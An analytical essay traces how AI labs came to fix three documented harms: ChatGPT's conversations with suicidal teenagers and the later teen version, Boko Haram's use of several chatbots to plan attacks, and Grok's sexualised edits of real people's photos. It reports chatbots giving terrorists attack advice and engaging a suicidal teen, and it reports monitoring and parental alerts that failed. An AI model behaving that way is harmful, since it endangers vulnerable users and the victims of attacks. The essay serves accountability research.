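No one seems to have run that experiment on AI labs. The nearest substitute is to trace real harms from the first injury to the fix, asking who was hurt and where, who noticed, how the company found out, how long it took to act, and which users the change covered. Three recent harms are documented well enough to trace this way: ChatGPT's conversations with suicidal teenagers, Boko Haram's use of chatbots in Nigeria, and the sexualised images that Grok produced in January 2026.

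### Teenagers and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life in April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents learned of the conversations only when they looked through his phone afterwards, and in August they sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm while he was still alive. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

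If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's automated monitoring detected the danger, but the flags didn't bring in anyone who could help him. OpenAI had also received a public warning in 2024, when a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that one of them had drawn her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide (reported in KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

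OpenAI moved quickly after the Raines sued. In early September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its plan to restructure, wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI released its first parental controls later that month, about five months after Adam died but only one month after the lawsuit. In January 2026 it said it would start predicting users' ages so it could apply stricter rules to minors who hadn't given their age. Florida's attorney general sued in June, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Tech Policy Press reported that eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe for children when it wasn't.

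This order of events suggests that American lawsuits sped up the fixes, but doesn't prove it. Primetel's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT for Teenagers worldwide* (2026) links the August launch to Adam's death. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) doesn't mention the lawsuits and presents the product as a continuation of earlier work. A company that wants teenagers to use its product for homework also has commercial reasons to reassure their parents.

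OpenAI rolled out the new protections globally, so they reached far more people than the families who sued. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* explains that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software judges to be under 18, gets the teen version automatically. A teenager in Lagos gets it without hiring a lawyer, filing a complaint or having a parent with an account. This is probably the clearest case so far of harm in one country leading to protection worldwide.

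### How well the teen version works

In October 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to some kind of help. The table shows the results for those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

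| The response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages don't show how much the responses changed on individual topics. The share that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about drugs and alcohol. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the teen version may not have caused either change.

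The headline *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) is therefore too strong. ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay, but it still responded to teenagers who brought up suicide. The psychiatrists thought much of what it said was clinically sound. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm, and it often urged the teenager to tell a parent.

The alerts to parents did worse. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and spent between five minutes and an hour explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after the accounts are linked. That may explain some of the failures, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer. In the main tests, which lasted weeks, parents received four alerts, one of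 them three days after the first serious disclosure.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. Four alerts are too few to establish this. Even so, there is a practical problem, because a parent who has turned the feature on may reasonably take the absence of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI offers the product worldwide, but the outside testers all worked from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the company is based. They can't tell a parent in India whether ChatGPT recommends an Indian hotline, or whether a message in Hindi triggers an alert.

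### The fit in India

OpenAI knew before the launch that some of these features were poorly suited to India. In February 2026, days before an international AI summit in New Delhi, it published a Teen Safety Blueprint for India. NDTV's *"Blackout Hours" And More Tools In OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint For India* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a survey by the RATI Foundation, an Indian child-safety organisation, in which 62% of teenagers used shared devices. According to Creative Brands, the blueprint also drew on the foundation's finding that most safety tools are designed for English speakers with private devices.

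The proposed measures were nonetheless much the same as in the general blueprint that OpenAI published in November 2025. In both, the company would estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to minors and to anyone whose age it couldn't tell. Parents would link their account to their child's by email, choose hours when the child couldn't use ChatGPT, and get an alert if the child seemed to intend self-harm.

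The Indian version seems to differ mainly in how it describes the problem and in whom OpenAI consulted. TelecomLive's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI launches Teen Safety Blueprint for India* and Business Today's *OpenAI unveils Teen Safety Blueprint to protect young AI users in India* (2026) both report that the company said it had spoken to policymakers, regulators, educators, child-safety experts and mental health practitioners. OpenAI (2026) also announced a Japanese version in March, and its European version, *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, refers to binding laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

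Suppose a 14-year-old girl in Lucknow uses ChatGPT on her father's phone, logged in to his account. She has no account of her own for him to link to his. OpenAI has promised to apply the teen protections if it lacks the information to estimate a user's age, but this account contains plenty of information, mostly about her father, who is in his forties. Even if she had a linked account, an alert about her might appear on the phone she was using.

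The tests in California suggest that age prediction would probably not help the girl who shares her father's account. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle-school homework and asking their parents for lifts. ChatGPT acknowledged that it was talking to a 13-year-old, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. Those accounts contained only a child's conversations, so one that mixes a girl's questions with her father's should be harder to classify.

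The 62% figure doesn't measure how many teenagers are in this position. Some presumably log in to their own accounts on a shared phone, and some may also have their own phone. Sharing could even make harm easier to notice, because a mother or brother might come across a worrying conversation. Adam Raine's parents saw his conversations only after he died. But a teenager who shares a phone and expects relatives to look may delete such conversations.

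OpenAI would defend itself by saying that it is relying more on built-in protections because tools for individual parents don't suit many Indian families. That choice is sensible in India and elsewhere. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parental controls don't help most families anywhere, because people don't understand them or don't use them. Indian teenagers who have their own accounts and give their real ages get the built-in protections immediately.

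But the girl in Lucknow doesn't, and OpenAI knew about families like hers without anyone having to complain. It described the problem six months before the launch, but kept email linking and an age predictor that works on whole accounts. OpenAI failed to fix the problem more than it failed to notice it. The *Indian Express* raised the same difficulty after the launch, according to a summary in SuperKalam's *The many hurdles ChatGPT for Teens safeguards could run into*.

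OpenAI has also planned workshops for parents and teachers in Indian cities, partly to hear about families' experiences with AI (Outlook Business, *OpenAI launches Open Dialogues initiative to address AI youth safety in India*). The workshops could reach people who would never fill in a form, but probably few who live far from a city.

The law may still give teenagers in some places more protection than others. Common Sense Media found that settings for personalised advertising were on by default in new teen accounts, although its testers saw no adverts. A new California law will require OpenAI to turn those settings off for teenagers in the state. Teenagers elsewhere will get the same change only if the company chooses to extend it.

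### Boko Haram

Boko Haram's use of chatbots endangered people in north-east Nigeria, but those people could hardly have reported it, because someone who survives an attack on a town can't tell whether the attackers consulted ChatGPT. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, learned of this use by talking to the attackers. The title of her July 2026 study begins with a former commander's remark, "God has helped us, and so will AI".

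Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both factions had set up special units to use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Commanders sought advice on weapons, planning attacks and what had gone wrong in earlier ones, while ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander recalls first seeing OpenAI's logo at a training session in 2023 or 2024.

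If this use began in 2023, it went on for about three years before the public heard about it. Experts had mostly relied on what jihadists posted online, so they mostly found propaganda. An article from GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". Juelich got a different picture because former members were willing to talk to her. She told France 24 that this had taken almost a decade of work on the subject and a lot of trust building (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026). A lab couldn't easily get such information by adding a button to its app.

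The misuse seems to have been hard to notice mainly because the users were secretive and many of their questions looked ordinary. One group, for example, asked how to jump a motorcycle over a trench, which a stunt rider could also ask. Language seems to have been less of an obstacle. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich says that the members apparently wrote to the chatbots mostly in English and Arabic. AI labs can easily find staff who read both.

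The labs may have noticed part of this. Former members told Juelich that chatbots had refused some of their requests and that companies had suspended some of their accounts. But a lab can suspend an account over one alarming message without learning who is behind it, and it won't recognise an organised group from several suspensions unless someone connects them. AI labs publish reports on misuse they catch, but in their replies to reporters about the study, none said that it had already known about Boko Haram's use of its chatbots.

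In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said that its rules forbid terrorist activity and that it can disable accounts and work with the police when it detects misuse. Anthropic pointed to its automated safeguards and threat intelligence teams, and added that no company could deal with such threats alone. Google disputed the findings. In The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a Google spokesman said the company's experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse".

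Juelich had briefed Google and Anthropic before she published. The companies generally said their safeguards had improved since the period she studied, but didn't point to anything they had changed because of her work. If they are right, Nigerians have benefited from improvements the labs made for other reasons. Outsiders can't easily check this. The same report describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, in which more than two dozen leading models fully refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. Some of the answers to the other 43% may have been harmless.

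The interviewees described events from memory, sometimes years later, and may have exaggerated how advanced their group was. Access to the tools was restricted, so some may have been repeating what others told them. Members of rival factions gave similar accounts, which makes invention less likely, but only the labs' records could confirm what the chatbots wrote.

The evidence is also old by AI standards. It covers 2023 and 2024, and only one of the former members could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Juelich didn't measure how much the chatbots helped, or claim that any attack would have been impossible without them.

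The OECD's incident monitor omitted some of this caution in an entry dated 11 July, a day after the study came out. The entry's AI-written summary, *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), states as fact that the misuse "directly improved their operational capabilities". The monitor recorded nothing that Juelich hadn't already found, and it made her findings sound firmer than they were.

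Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that information about terrorists' use of AI is scattered. Labs may see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies may have secret reports, and researchers like Juelich have interviews. Hersman wants a centre where vetted officials and company representatives can combine this information. People there might have connected suspended accounts with rumours from north-east Nigeria, if someone was collecting them.

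### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, governments on three continents reacted within two weeks to images made by Grok, which xAI had built into its social network, X. Users could upload a photograph of a real woman or child and have Grok edit it to show them undressed or in a bikini. Many of the images were public, and victims included politicians. The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) mentions images involving Sweden's deputy prime minister.

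| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India | Sent X a formal notice to take down the content and report on its actions within 72 hours |
| 5 | United Kingdom | Ofcom, the media regulator, demanded an explanation |
| 8 | European Union | The Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok |
| 9 | X | Limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
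| 10 | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 | United Kingdom | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 | California | The attorney general opened an investigation |
| 14 | X | Stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |

X conceded little at first. On 2 January, the day of India's notice, Grok's account posted that xAI was improving its safeguards, according to Republic World's *After India, Britain Pulls Up Elon Musk's Grok for Sexually Explicit Photos* (2026). Because a chatbot wrote the post, it is weak evidence of what the company was doing. X's safety team put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*).

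The restriction to paying subscribers came a day after the Commission's order and a week after India's notice. It reduced the number of people who could make the images, but anyone who paid could still make them. Indonesia blocked Grok the day after the restriction, and Malaysia followed. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

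The broader restriction followed within hours of the announcement in California, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok’s image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. But X had probably been working on the fix before that day. By then it had lost access to two countries and faced a British investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or a court order to block the site. The record doesn't show how much each of these pressures contributed to the fix.

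The Grok case shows that pressure can also come from outside heavily regulated markets. India acted before Britain or the EU, and Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, took the most drastic step. Neither has a law that would have required xAI to report the harm, but both had other laws to use. The Standard's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* notes that Indonesia's digital minister cited strict anti-pornography laws, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes India's notice as a response to X's failure to meet its legal duties.

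The harm was also visible to governments that had no special channel to xAI. An official in Jakarta could see the images on X and understand them without translation, and victims could recognise themselves in them. Neither would be true of bad medical advice in a private chat.

The fix also varied by country. X applied the ban on editing photographs of real people to all users, but said it would block them from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images are illegal. A woman's protection from some of these images therefore depended on the law where the person making them lived. The editing ban applied to the Grok account on X, so it didn't guarantee that the separate Grok app would refuse the same request.

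The DW report on the changes quotes a Commission spokesman who promised to assess whether they protected "citizens in the EU". That is his job, but a regulator in Brussels could therefore be satisfied while the images remained available elsewhere. Malaysia restored access to Grok later that month, and the EU banned such systems in its July amendment to the AI Act.

### Harms nobody noticed

A broad restriction on the Grok images came 12 days after the first government's notice, whereas Boko Haram's use of chatbots took about three years to become public. This difference may not be due to location, because the Grok images were also more visible than Boko Haram's chatbot use, and India and Indonesia readily noticed them.

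A larger problem is that all three harms are ones that somebody noticed. All of them also drew wide coverage in English, which is partly why there is enough evidence to trace them. Leaving aside harms that a lab fixes by accident:

share of harms fixed = share noticed × share of noticed harms that get fixed

Cases like these provide evidence only about how often labs fix the harms they notice. Suppose that labs fix 80% of the harms they notice in every country, but notice 50% of the harms in Country A and 5% of those in Country B. They will then fix 40% of all harms in A and 4% in B. Someone who studied only noticed cases would find the same 80% in both countries, however many cases they collected, and might conclude that location made no difference.

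Similarly, the delays are misleading because researchers can measure a delay only once it has ended. Anyone choosing cases in June 2026 would have left out Boko Haram, even though the group had been using chatbots since 2023. A harm that also began in 2023 but comes to light only in 2030 is missing from every list today. The average delay among known cases is therefore too short, because the longest delays are the most likely to be missing.
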